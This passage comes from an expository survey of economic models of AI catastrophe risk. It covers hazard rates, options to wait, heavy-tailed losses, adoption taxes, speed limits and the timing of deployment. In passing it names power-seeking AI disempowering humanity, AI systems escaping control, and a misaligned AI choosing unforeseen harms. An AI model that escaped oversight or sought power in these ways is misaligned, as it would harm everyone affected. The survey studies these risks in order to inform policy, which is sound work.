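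Whether to keep each person's answers together depends on why those answers agree. If they reflect general optimism or pessimism, mixing answers from different people removes some of the bias. If they follow from a coherent view of how AI works, they are right or wrong together, and mixing produces combinations that nobody believes. The survey data don't show which explanation is correct.

### Which catastrophe, and by when

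Estimates also differ because they measure different events. Carlsmith estimates the probability that power-seeking AI systems will cause permanent disempowerment amounting to an existential catastrophe by 2070, and Bates drops the 2070 deadline. Growiec and Prettner count both extinction and permanent disempowerment as doom, but the survival probability in their welfare formula is the chance that people are still alive. Using the tree's total in that formula would treat disempowered people as dead.

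If Carlsmith is right about everything else, extinction alone must be less likely than his 5 percent, since people could lose control of the future and still survive. He gives no separate figure for extinction, but if half of the catastrophes he counts ended in it, its probability would be about 2.6 percent.

Later work has tended to examine the individual steps more closely instead of multiplying them into another estimate. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) starts from claims close to Carlsmith's premises and adds the precondition that some AI systems know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, go further and reject a single multiplication for all AI risk, because the relevant factors depend on how the harm comes about. An AI acting on its own needs considerable autonomy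 to do great harm, but a person can do great harm with an AI that has little. The paper distinguishes extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, and points out that people live in many places and might adapt even after a global disaster. Evidence that AI could cause such a disaster is therefore not yet evidence that it could kill everyone.

Sienicki and Sienicki also give a physical reason for correlation. If essential institutions all rely on the same AI models, one fault can affect them all at once. They don't estimate the probability of extinction, which is reasonable given how little anyone knows about several of the steps. But without that estimate, a planner lacks the number that the economic models need.

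### Wide uncertainty is not low risk

Low results were common because the people Bates surveyed disagreed with one another. That disagreement is a fact about the people, though, and would be just as wide if the true risk were high. An author can also make a typical result as small as they like by adding uncertain steps to the chain.

More uncertainty does not always make survival look more likely. In the example at the start of this section, the average hazard stayed at 1 percent while the range widened. Suppose instead that our best guess is 1 percent a year, but it could be ten times too high or ten times too low. With equal odds on 0.1 and 10 percent, the average hazard is about 5 percent. The chance of surviving the next ten years falls from 90 percent, at a known 1 percent hazard, to 68 percent. Over a century, however, the chance of survival rises from 37 to 45 percent.

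Some critics would rather governments did not use these numbers at all. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts forecasts of existential risk as an academic exercise, but argues that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Its example is a limit on the open release of AI models, which would burden the people and companies who benefit from open models. This argument is about what governments may impose on their citizens, and it would hold even if the risk were in fact high. It doesn't show that the risk is small, and unreliable estimates are a poor basis for either reassurance or alarm.

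## What changes when the course of events is itself random?

Research cannot reveal a hazard rate that depends on breakthroughs, accidents and political reactions that have not happened yet, though it might reveal one that is fixed but unknown. Modeling a rate that depends on future events requires a random process, a rule that gives the probability of each possible change without determining which changes occur.

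### Drifts, jumps and a moving hazard rate

If the value V of deploying an AI system follows geometric Brownian motion, the process used for share prices, then over a short time dt it changes by

dV = αV dt + σV dz,

where α is the drift, or steady growth rate, σ is the volatility, or typical size of the shocks, and dz is a random shock that averages zero. With a drift of 2 percent and a volatility of 40 percent, V has about a two-in-three chance of ending the year between 37 percent lower and 40 percent higher than it began. Its average grows by 2 percent a year, but its median shrinks by 6 percent, because equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel. (A 50 percent rise followed by a 50 percent fall leaves 75 percent.) A few very lucky paths hold the average up.

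In a jump process, a quantity stays the same for a while and then changes abruptly. The simplest kind is the Poisson process, in which jumps arrive at an average rate of λ a year, no matter how long ago the last one came. If the jumps have random sizes with an average of ξ, their total after t years averages λξt. A catastrophe with a constant hazard rate h is the first jump of a Poisson process with λ = h.

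The hazard rate can also follow a random process. Chance then affects both the path of the hazard and the date of the catastrophe, and the survival probability S(t) is the average of e^(−H) over all possible paths. For example, the rate could be redrawn at regular intervals from the two in the previous section, 0.1 and 1.9 percent a year, with equal odds each time.

| How often chance redraws the hazard | Chance of surviving 100 years |
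|---|---|
| Once, at the start | 53% |
| Every 25 years | 41% |
| Every year | 37% |
| Never (a known 1 percent) | 37% |

Yearly fluctuations in the hazard nearly cancel out over a century, so leaving them out of a model barely changes its results. Fluctuations that last for decades act more like an unknown constant. Anyone who models the hazard as random therefore has to decide how long a dangerous period lasts, with no history of AI catastrophes from which to estimate it.

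### The option to wait

Randomness matters more when someone has to make a choice they can't undo. The standard model comes from the economics of investment, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set it out in a 1994 textbook. A firm can pay a fixed, known cost I once, at any time, to receive a project worth V. The firm cannot get the money back, and V follows geometric Brownian motion.

Suppose the discount rate ρ is 5 percent and the project's value V grows at a drift α of 2 percent. Without randomness, waiting a year saves the firm ρI, the interest on the cost I, but loses (ρ − α)V because the project grows more slowly than the discount rate. The firm should invest when the two are equal, at V = ρI/(ρ − α), or 1.67 times the cost. So even with perfect foresight, the firm should wait past the point where the project breaks even.

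With randomness, let F(V) be the value of the right to invest later. This right earns no income, so its expected growth has to equal the discount rate:

½σ²V²F″ + αVF′ = ρF.

A solution is F = A × V^β, where β is the root above 1 of

½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ = ρ.

Two conditions apply at the threshold V\*, where the firm invests. The right to wait must be worth exactly what investing brings, so F(V\*) = V\* − I. The two values must also change at the same rate there, so F′(V\*) = 1, because otherwise the firm would gain by moving the threshold slightly. Together they give

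V\* = β/(β − 1) × I.

| Volatility | β | Invest when V reaches | If V starts equal to the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 | 1.67 × cost | The firm invests after 26 years |
| 20% | 1.58 | 2.7 × cost | It has an even chance of investing within 55 years |
| 40% | 1.25 | 5 × cost | It has a 30% chance of ever investing |

Waiting lets the firm avoid the bad outcomes and keep the good ones. Suppose a project costs 100 and is worth 120 today, and next year it will be worth either 180 or 60, with equal odds. Investing now gains 20. Waiting a year and investing only after good news gains 80 half the time, which is worth about 38 today at a discount rate of 5 percent. The project's average value is 120 in both years, so the whole advantage comes from being able to decline the investment after bad news.

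The same reasoning applies to AI if the irreversible cost is a chance of catastrophe. If deployment carries a one-off risk of 1 percent and the future without AI is worth 1,000, the expected loss is about 10. Under a simple cost-benefit comparison, deployment is worthwhile once its benefits exceed 10. If those benefits have a volatility of 40 percent, however, a planner should wait until they reach about 50. This calculation holds the risk at 1 percent however long the planner waits, so the delay is worthwhile even if nobody does safety research in the meantime.

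But waiting helps only if the news arrives without anyone acting. In a separate study of projects with uncertain costs, Pindyck distinguishes uncertainty about prices, which change whatever the firm does, from uncertainty about technical difficulties, which the firm discovers only as it builds. The two affect the decision very differently. Some of the uncertainty about AI is probably technical in this sense, because developers learn how a system behaves by training and testing it, and would learn little of that by waiting.

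Economists generally believe that more volatility raises the threshold. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment Timing in a Real Options Model* (2020) points out that Dixit and Pindyck's confirmation of this depends on an implicit assumption about the project's risk-adjusted return. The discount rate is 5 percent throughout the table. If investors demanded 10 percent from the most volatile project, its threshold would fall from 5 to 2.8 times the cost. Rivals can also take the opportunity away, which Tan (2025) uses in *The Suicide Region* to explain why the United States and China are accelerating despite the danger.

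### A single developer of general AI

*Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* (Gries and Naudé, 2022) applies the option to wait to one firm or government agency trying to build an AI with general abilities. It uses jumps instead of small shocks because AI research has advanced and stalled abruptly. In 1973, for example, the Lighthill Report found that the field's discoveries had not had the impact researchers had promised, and investment in Britain collapsed. New techniques for training neural networks started the current boom around 2006.

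At any moment the developer can launch the system it has and earn a profit that starts at Y. Before the launch, Y jumps up after breakthroughs and down after backlashes such as new regulation. After the launch, profits follow a second jump process. The yearly research cost C and the interest rate r are fixed and known. By year T, the developer has spent, with interest,

I(T) = C × (e^(rT) − 1)/r,

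and it launches when Y reaches

Y\* = β/(β − 1) × (r − adjustment for jumps after the launch) × I(T).

The first factor is the same as in the standard model, although β now depends on the jumps. The threshold rises as the research goes on. At 5 percent interest, $1 billion a year adds up to $34 billion after 20 years and $128 billion after 40.

The expected wait depends on the average yearly effect of the jumps, λ₁(p/η₁ − q/η₂). Here λ₁ is the average number of jumps a year, p is the fraction that are breakthroughs, with average size 1/η₁, and q is the fraction that are backlashes, with average size 1/η₂. If a jump comes every five years on average, 60 percent are breakthroughs, and both kinds have an average size of 0.5, the average effect is 0.02 a year. If breakthroughs and backlashes are equally common, with the same average sizes, the average effect is zero and the expected wait is infinite.

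More frequent or larger jumps can bring the launch forward or delay it, and Gries and Naudé call both effects "generally ambiguous". They still conclude that general AI will take too long and cost too much for most private entrepreneurs, so a government or a very large company is most likely to build it. Their equations don't establish this, because they estimate none of the parameters. The rising threshold is also doubtful, because money already spent on research is gone whether or not the developer launches, so it should not affect the timing. Their formula subtracts this money at the launch, as if a developer that never launched would never have to pay it.

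The model also does not include a catastrophe. Gries and Naudé discuss safety only when interpreting the results. They note that a developer may release an early, still-unsafe prototype if large profits seem likely after the launch. A developer that ignores harm to others would wait only to increase its own profits, so its option to wait would not protect anyone else.

### Scenarios, underwriters and a sum of jumps

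Modelers need to know which catastrophic jumps to include before they can build them into a model. *Dark Speculation*, by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three colleagues at Harvard, sorts possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that no one has yet imagined. It proposes a way to imagine some of the catastrophes in the last group.

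The idea comes from terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from detailed imaginary attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. Under the proposal, an agency would write similar stories about AI. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI to design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 subway passengers to it. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would then estimate how often such an event would happen and what it would cost. The agency would add their figures to its running total, publish them with the story, and then repeat the process with a new story.

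For each type of catastrophe, the model is

X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (sum of the jumps up to time t),

where w(t) is the accumulated effect of small random shocks. This is a **Lévy process**, in which changes over equal periods have the same distribution and don't depend on the past. The useful property is that independent Lévy processes add up to another Lévy process, so underwriters can study each type of catastrophe separately. The proposal leaves the slow trend and the small shocks aside and estimates only the jumps. Their expected cost per year is the sum of λ × ξ over all the types.

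Suppose the underwriters expect one scenario to occur every 200 years and cost $100 billion, and another to occur every 1,000 years and cost $2 trillion. The expected loss is $0.5 billion plus $2 billion, or $2.5 billion a year. If an analyst who relies on history notices each imagined risk with probability π, the analyst's estimate falls short by an average of (1 − π)λξ per risk, where λ is the risk's yearly rate and ξ is its cost. With π at 20 percent, the estimate averages $0.5 billion a year. The analysis also shows that if such analysts improve over time, the early rounds of speculation help most, and that the agency should continue as long as the next round is worth more than it costs.

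These results follow almost directly from the assumptions. The analyst's shortfall is measured against the underwriters' estimate, so anyone who misses a scenario falls short by definition, whether or not the underwriters are right. The model allows underwriters to make errors but assumes that the errors average zero, and a consistent error could not be detected for events that have never happened. Carpenter and colleagues consider underwriters who exaggerate, and show that a single alarming scenario could push the total past the level at which a regulator would block AI. Their remedy is to separate the people who write the scenarios from the people who estimate how often the scenarios would occur. If the underwriters are sceptical enough, they will give a far-fetched disaster a very low frequency. The model assumes that the two groups are independent. Nobody has tested the procedure, and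 Carpenter and colleagues recommend trying it as the best way to find out whether it is useful.

Two of the limits the paper lists are particularly important for AI. Real attacks may come in clusters, for instance after someone discovers a new exploit, but the jumps in the model do not depend on what came before. A misaligned AI might also choose exactly the harmful actions that people had not imagined, so it could be safer to keep some scenarios secret.

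Existential catastrophe fits the framework awkwardly. It can happen only once, so the process ends at that jump, and the hazard rate h is the sum of the frequencies of all scenarios that lead to it. The sum is correct only if no two scenarios describe the same event. A detailed scenario is also far less likely than the kind of disaster it represents, since a bomb at one street corner on one Tuesday is only one of thousands of possible attacks. Underwriters would have to know whether they were estimating the frequency of the specific scenario or of that kind of disaster.

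### Heavy tails and unlimited expected loss

*Dark Speculation* multiplies a frequency by an average loss, which it assumes is finite. Some distributions have no finite average. A distribution has a **heavy tail** if very large values become rarer only slowly. Suppose a disaster costs at least $1 million and its possible costs increase in tenfold steps.

| A loss ten times as large is rarer by a factor of | Average loss without a cap | Capped at $1 quadrillion | Capped at $1 quintillion |
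|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1.9 million | $1.9 million | $1.9 million |
| 10 | Infinite | $9.1 million | $11.8 million |
| 5 | Infinite | $921 million | $7.4 billion |

In the middle row, every step adds the same amount to the average, so the sum grows without limit. A cap makes it finite. In the last row, though, the average depends heavily on where the cap is, and an analyst who had recorded thousands of ordinary disasters would still know little about that average.

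In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that such a tail can arise solely because people are unsure of the parameters of the distribution they face. If future consumption is C = e^(−x), a large x is a disaster. With utility curvature γ = 2, the wellbeing lost is proportional to 1/C = e^x. When x follows a normal distribution with a known spread, huge losses are so rare that the average of e^x is finite. If people have to estimate the spread from limited data, their forecast of x typically follows a Student's t distribution instead, whose tail shrinks only like a power of x. The average is then infinite, because e^x grows faster than any power of x.

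More data makes the tail thinner, but Weitzman stresses that Bayesian learning does not remove it. Taken literally, this result, known as the Dismal Theorem, would justify paying almost anything to reduce a small chance of disaster.

Nordhaus (2010), another economist of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. Jones's formula illustrates one of these conditions. With γ = 2, a person's yearly wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today, so it is 6 now. It reaches zero, the value Jones gives to extinction, when consumption falls to a seventh of its present level. At a hundredth of the present level it is −93, so under the formula a very poor world is far worse than an empty one, and the infinite loss comes entirely from such very poor worlds.

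If nothing can be worse than extinction, the loss per person can't exceed 6, and the expected loss can't exceed 6 times the probability of disaster. Putting a finite monetary value on life also limits the loss. In a model where humanity either goes extinct or survives, the expected loss is then the probability of extinction multiplied by a finite number, and the shape of the tail affects the expected loss only by changing that probability.

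Weitzman answered an early version of the criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and in Weitzman (2011) he said he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular formalism. That seems reasonable, because the table shows that rare extremes can still dominate the average even when a cap removes the infinity.

### A simulation of AI regulation

Herzog (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?*, tries to quantify these ideas for AI. He values each of 8 billion lives at $9 million, or $72 quadrillion for all of humanity, and multiplies this total by a probability. To get the probability, he fits a statistical model to US productivity growth, derives low, middle and high growth paths, and converts them into risks for 2100 of 0.002, 0.004 and 0.006 percent. The expected costs are $1.44 trillion, $2.88 trillion and $4.32 trillion.

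Herzog writes that modelling catastrophes requires heavy tails, but his risk formula is an exponential density, δe^(−δL), where L is the intensity of AI use. An exponential tail is not heavy, and the fixed value of life also caps the loss. He suggests that heavy tails would make the risk of extinction much higher than his figures but doesn't calculate that risk. His probabilities are based on productivity data and an assumed link between productivity and danger, not on evidence about AI accidents. With Carlsmith's 5 percent, the same multiplication gives $3.6 quadrillion, more than 800 times Herzog's highest figure.

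His other main finding is that society should protect itself against existential risk either fully or not at all, which he reads as a choice between prohibition and laissez-faire. This result comes from a separate optimisation with no randomness. Each unit of protection costs the same and removes the same amount of danger, so if one unit is worth buying, the next one is too. With diminishing returns to protection, the best policy could lie in between.

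### When an average is enough

Carpenter and colleagues assume that the decision-maker is neutral towards risk, so a 1 percent yearly chance of losing $100 billion counts the same as a certain yearly loss of $1 billion. Under that assumption, only the average loss matters. But the average of a random quantity is a misleading guide to the average loss when harm is not proportional to that quantity. In the earlier example of a safest speed, transition risk grew with the square of the speed of progress. If progress spends equal time at 0.5 and 1.5 times today's pace, its average speed is unchanged, but the average of its square is 1.25 times as large, so transition risk would be 25 percent higher than under steady progress. If the risk were proportional to speed, the alternation would make no difference.

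Averages are also misleading when people can react to events. Suppose the danger of running Jones's AI is the hazard that is redrawn at random every year, with 10 percent growth and log utility. The threshold g/h in his stopping rule is then 100 in a safe year and 5.3 in a dangerous one. A year of life is already worth 6 years of consumption, which is between the two thresholds, so a planner who sees each year's hazard in advance would run the AI only in safe years. Over a century, this planner gets about 50 years of growth at a total risk of 5 percent. A planner who knows only the average hazard of 1 percent gets Jones's original result of 40 years of growth at a risk of 33 percent.

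The first planner gets more growth with less than a sixth of the risk, but only if a reliable warning comes before each dangerous year and people can still switch the AI off. Without the warning, people would have to learn about the danger while exposed to it.

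## What should be done while the danger is still being learned?

People learn slowly from exposure if their only evidence is that the catastrophe has not happened yet. Suppose again that the yearly hazard is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 percent. The chance of surviving five years is 99.5 percent in the safe case and 90.9 percent in the dangerous one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the dangerous case after five uneventful years is

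(0.5 × 0.909) / (0.5 × 0.909 + 0.5 × 0.995) = 47.8 percent.

It began at 50 percent, and it would still be about 14 percent after a century without a catastrophe.

A catastrophe would settle whether AI is dangerous, but too late for anyone to act, so useful warnings have to come from lesser events, such as people stopping an AI system that has escaped control. Suppose these warnings are ten times as frequent as catastrophes, arriving at a rate of 1 percent a year in the safe case and 19 percent in the dangerous one.

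| Evidence after five years without a catastrophe | Probability of the dangerous case | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody looks for warnings | 48% | 0.96% |
| No warning | 27% | 0.59% |
| One warning | 88% | 1.68% |
| Two warnings | 99% | 1.89% |

In Jones's example with log utility and 10 percent growth, a planner who has run the AI for five years should stop if the hazard is above about 1.5 percent. If the planner applies that rule to the average hazard, five years of survival don't change the decision, but a single warning does.

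These figures depend on an assumed link between warnings and catastrophes, which nobody has measured for AI. If warnings were equally common whether the hazard was high or low, they would provide no evidence about its size. A period without warnings is reassuring only if people would have noticed and reported any that occurred.

### A technology that may turn out to be harmful

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology while people are still learning whether it is dangerous. In their model, each of many sectors uses either an old technology or a new one. In their numerical example, the two technologies start equally productive, but the old one improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 percent.

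In the model, there is a 20 percent chance that the new technology will lead to a disaster. If so, the disaster arrives at a rate of 5 percent a year, which makes the average wait 20 years. From then on, every sector that uses the new technology suffers yearly damage worth between one and five times its output. Each of these sectors has a 50 percent chance of being unable to switch back. Chance determines whether the disaster comes, when it comes, and which sectors are stuck. The growth rates and the damage in each sector are known.

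Let μ be the probability that a disaster will eventually happen. The hazard rate is h = 0.05 × μ. Initially μ is 20 percent, so h is 1 percent a year. If no disaster has happened, μ falls to 8.4 percent after 20 years and 3.3 percent after 40. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that μ falls at this pace whether or not anyone uses the technology, because people can gradually recognise many possible misuses before it is widespread.

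A planner should switch a sector to the new technology when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it:

Q_N − Q_O > h × η × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Q_O and Q_N are the sector's output with the old and the new technology, and g_O and g_N are their growth rates. η is the chance of being stuck, δ is the damage as a multiple of output, and ρ is the discount rate, set at 4 percent. The first term in the brackets is the old output that a stuck sector gives up forever, and the second is the damage beyond what the new technology produces. With these numbers, the rule gives the following dates.

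| Damage, as a multiple of output | Year of adoption, 2.6% growth | Year of adoption, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 9 |
| 2 | 29 | 37 |
| 3 | 35 | 48 |
| 4 | 40 | 54 |
| 5 | 43 | 59 |

Adoption is gradual because some sectors cannot return to the old technology after a disaster and because the damage differs between sectors. If every sector could return, η would be zero and all of them should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive. If the damage were the same everywhere, they should all wait and then adopt it on the same day.

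Adoption also accelerates. With 2.6 percent growth, 11 years pass between the first two rows of the table but only 3 between the last two. Expected damage is proportional to μ, so once μ is small, halving it again makes the technology acceptable in sectors where the damage would be much greater.

Surprisingly, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Waiting a year forfeits only that year's gain, whereas a stuck sector's losses last forever and grow with the technology. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6 percent a year has a present value 71 times the first year's loss. If it grows by 3.8 percent, the multiple is 500. Faster growth still leads the least harmful sectors to adopt sooner, and in this example it raises total adoption for about the first 22 years.

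This result requires damage that exceeds the technology's output and grows with its capabilities. If the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth means adoption should be faster. The factor of 500 comes from a growth rate that stays just below the discount rate forever. The strength of the effect also depends on assuming that people value each extra unit of consumption equally, however rich they are (γ = 0). Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that Jones found utility curvature to be very important, but leave it for later work.

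Private firms adopt too early because they count only part of the damage. In one illustration, each firm counts the square root of the damage multiple, so firms in a sector with a multiple of 4 act as if the multiple were 2. With 2.6 percent growth, they adopt in year 29 instead of year 40. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

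A tax on use can correct this if the government sets it separately for each sector. For the sector that adopts 11 years too early, the right tax in year 29 is about 20 percent of its output. The tax eventually falls to zero only if people learn faster than the technology improves, which here means the disaster's arrival rate, 5 percent, exceeds the growth rate. A single tax for all sectors can delay adoption but can't change its order. If the order is wrong, the government can do better than a single tax by banning the technology in the most harmful sectors until it seems safe. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some ban of this kind is better than no regulation if firms in every sector ignore part of the damage.

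### When only use reveals the harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people can wait for news without taking any risk. If a disaster was ever going to happen, there is an 88 percent chance that it would have happened by year 43, when the last sector adopts the technology in the slower-growth case. The economist Joshua Gans (not the Gan who modelled the takeoff period) questions the assumption that people can get this news without using the technology. His *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024 manuscript; final version published in a journal in 2025) compares learning from use with learning in a laboratory.

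His model has two periods. AI brings a benefit b in each period and, if it is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. Both are proportional to the share x of the economy that uses AI. When people can learn only from use, the chance that they discover harm in the first period is also x, so only full use is certain to reveal it.

Suppose that the benefit of AI is b = 1, the damage if it is harmful is d = 4, and the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. Without any learning, the planner should adopt AI if the probability of harm is below b/d, or 25 percent. Now suppose that using AI in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, and that people can abandon it before the second. If the probability of harm is 35 percent, full use in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.4. But there is a 65 percent chance that AI proves safe and can be used again, which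 adds 0.65 × 0.9 = 0.585. The total is 0.185, so the planner should try AI despite expecting it to do more harm than good in the first period. Under these conditions, full adoption is worthwhile up to a 39 percent probability of harm.

If adoption is irreversible, the value of learning from use is

0.9 × μ × x(1 − x) × (d − b),

where μ is now the probability of harm. People discover harm with probability x, but the discovery protects only the share 1 − x that has not yet adopted. This value is highest when half the economy uses AI, and zero when everyone does. The table compares the best first-period adoption under each assumption. Laboratory tests find 90 percent of harmful systems in this example. (The manuscript's formulas for the best adoption contain slips, so the figures here come directly from its payoffs.)

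| Probability of harm | No learning | Use reveals harm, reversible | Use reveals harm, irreversible | Tests reveal harm, reversible | Tests reveal harm, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All | All | All | All |
| 20% | All | All | 69% | All | None |
| 28% | None | All | 42% | None | None |
| 35% | None | All | None | None | None |

Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that irreversibility is a reason for caution. They disagree because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that information comes with time, so a planner can wait for it. If information comes only with use, a pause delays both the benefits and the discovery of harm. When the probability of harm is 20 percent and adoption is irreversible, the planner should adopt no AI in the first period if tests reveal harm, but should adopt it in 69 percent of the economy if only use reveals harm. Acemoglu and Lensman mention that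 early adoption might help people learn, in which case experiments in a few sectors might make sense, but they don't model this.

The better assumption depends on the type of harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when the process being tested stays the same outside the laboratory, as with medicines or building materials. They work less well when harm depends on how people react. For example, a school can't learn from testing the software how students will adapt to AI over several years. Economic Policy's summary of the work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, adds misinformation and job losses to the harms that are hard to judge without real use.

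Gans writes mainly about harms of this kind, which resemble those of earlier information technology. His argument for faster adoption doesn't easily apply to an AI that might escape human control, because the first clear evidence of the danger could be the escape itself.

Testing between the laboratory and full release can also reveal dangers. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) consider beta tests, in which a limited group uses a system, and red teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They propose that a regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require experiments, and then use the results to approve or withdraw the system. In their model, taxes alone don't achieve the best outcome because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what they believe.

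### A speed limit for firms that know more than the regulator

A regulator may not know whether developers learn from use, from time or from both. The economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo look for rules that do well in all three cases.

*Robust Technology Regulation* models a developer that learns privately as its technology advances. The rule with the best worst-case outcome charges a fixed fee for taking part and sets a hard limit on development. The developer pays nothing extra for further development below the limit, so it remains free to react to bad news. It has more to gain from development than society does, so whenever it chooses to stop early, the regulator would want it to stop too.

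The hard limit protects against a developer who continues because of slight optimism. If harm would come as a sudden disaster, each stage without one makes the developer slightly more confident, perhaps just enough to continue when a regulator with the same belief would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this kind of learning is the worst case for a broad class of rules, such as a constant tax on development. Without a limit, society's expected losses can grow indefinitely as the technology advances. The five uneventful years at the start of this section likewise justify only a little more confidence.

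*Technology Speed Limits* adds learning from the passage of time. The regulator works out how it would develop the technology itself, with only its own information. It then caps development at that path and lets developers choose any path below the cap, which can rise as new evidence arrives.

For example, suppose a firm can run a technology at any scale from 0 to 10 for two years but can never reduce the scale. At scale l, society gains l a year if the technology is safe and loses l² a year if it is harmful. The technology has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, and a public test after the first year exposes 60 percent of harmful technologies.

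If only the first year mattered, the regulator would choose the scale that maximises 0.8l − 0.2l², which is 2. But whatever it builds in the first year will still be running if the test reveals harm, so it should set a speed limit of 1.25 for that year. If the test finds nothing, the probability of harm falls to 9 percent and the regulator should raise the limit to 5. If the test reveals harm, the limit should stay at 1.25. Suppose the firm counts all of the gains but only a tenth of the harm.

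| What the firm knows | Society's average payoff with the speed limit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the regulator knows | 2.5 | −24 |
| From the start, whether the technology is safe | 5 | 16 |

A firm with no extra information follows the limit exactly, so society gets the 2.5 that the regulator would have achieved alone. No rule can guarantee more, since the firm may know nothing extra. A firm that knows more may choose to go slower, and then society does at least as well. Without the limit, a fully informed firm could have produced 16, but the regulator gives up that possibility to avoid −24.

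Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that both has the best guarantee and will not later give the regulator a reason to replace it. If the regulator could later have a reason to replace the rule, a firm might push ahead in the hope that the regulator would give in.

The results require that the firm knows everything the regulator knows, and that its payoffs are the same as society's except that harms count for less or gains for more. The guarantee covers only uncertainty about the firm, so the regulator still needs a probability of harm and an estimate of how good its test is. If the true probability of harm in the example were 50 percent instead of 20 percent, the same speed limit would give an average payoff of −3.1. Even when all the regulator's numbers are right, a harmful technology that passes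 the test will expand to 5.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where real limits should be set. They describe the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments as premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems "have not caused significant harm" and have taught people a great deal. That record is reasonable evidence about harms that would have appeared often by now, but a few years without a catastrophe barely change the estimated probability of a rare one.

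### Bad news that comes too late

All of these models assume that someone can still act after the harm appears. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, about half of the exposed sectors can switch back after a disaster. Gans's planner can abandon AI in a second period, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator can hold the technology at its first-year scale.

In Gans's reversible case, people who discover harm suffer only one period's damage before returning to their old lives. After an existential catastrophe, they could not return. If the damage, d, included the loss of those lives and of everyone's future, it might be 100 or more instead of 4. At 100, the highest probability of harm at which the planner would try AI falls from 39 to 1.9 percent.

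Warnings restore some of the value of learning, but only if they come before the catastrophe. If warnings arrive r times as often as catastrophes, and both arrive at constant rates, the chance that a warning comes first is r/(r + 1). This chance is 91 percent if warnings are ten times as frequent and 50 percent if they are equally frequent. People also need time to respond. In the dangerous case with a hazard of 1.9 percent a year, a five-year response leaves a 9 percent chance that the catastrophe happens before the response is complete.

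Rapid progress makes it harder to learn about the danger in time. At the speed of learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the probability that a disaster is coming would fall only from 20 to 18.8 percent during the 18-month takeoff period that Gan models. A deliberate test partway through could provide information sooner. But if most of the danger comes from the last and most capable systems, warnings from earlier systems may reveal little about it.

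Learning about a danger in time helps only if people have a better option. Gans points out that by the time harm appears, one design may have advanced so far that switching to a safer alternative is difficult or impossible. He therefore suggests funding several different approaches to AI in advance, even if most users adopt only one.

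## How long a delay is needed when nobody knows how productive safety research is?

People can also use a delay to make AI safer, even if they learn nothing new about how dangerous it is. How long they should wait then depends on how fast safety research lowers the risk, which nobody has measured. The simplest models assume this rate is known.

### One more month of safety, one more month of danger

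Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considers a superintelligent AI that people could deploy at any time. Deployment ends in catastrophe with probability p, which falls as safety work goes on. If it succeeds, the AI protects humanity from all other dangers. Until then, humanity faces a hazard rate h from threats such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The deployment is a transition risk and h is a state risk. The chance that humanity comes through both is

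S(T) × (1 − p(T)),

where T is the date of deployment and S(T) is the chance of surviving until then. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it raises 1 − p by a larger percentage than the hazard takes away. If p falls at a steady rate r, the two are equal when

p = h/(h + r).

If safety work cuts the deployment risk by 10 percent a year and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, people should deploy the AI once the deployment risk is down to about 1 percent. If that risk starts at 20 percent, this takes 30 years, and the total chance of catastrophe is about 4 percent. As long as the background hazard stays above some positive level, people should eventually deploy the AI, however dangerous it is, because extinction is certain in the long run without it.

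A government that cares mainly about its own survival would accept more risk. If it thinks it has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year, its cut-off is 9 percent. Binder warns that publishing a safety technique could backfire. If the technique lowers the risk to 5 percent, this government will deploy at once, even though waiting would be better for humanity. Publishing makes the world less safe only if somebody more careful would otherwise have deployed first.

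### Counting the people who die while waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses almost the same condition but counts a different danger. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who will nearly all die within decades if nothing changes. They have 40 years left on average, which he treats as a death rate of 2.5 percent a year. After a successful launch, he assumes, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and people can expect to live another 1,400 years. The launch risk at which they should stop waiting is

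p = (d₀ − d₁)/(d₀ + r),

where d₀ = 1/40 is the yearly death rate before the launch and d₁ = 1/1,400 is the rate after it. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, the cut-off is 19 percent, compared with 1 percent in Binder's example. Nearly all of the difference comes from counting ordinary deaths instead of only extinction.

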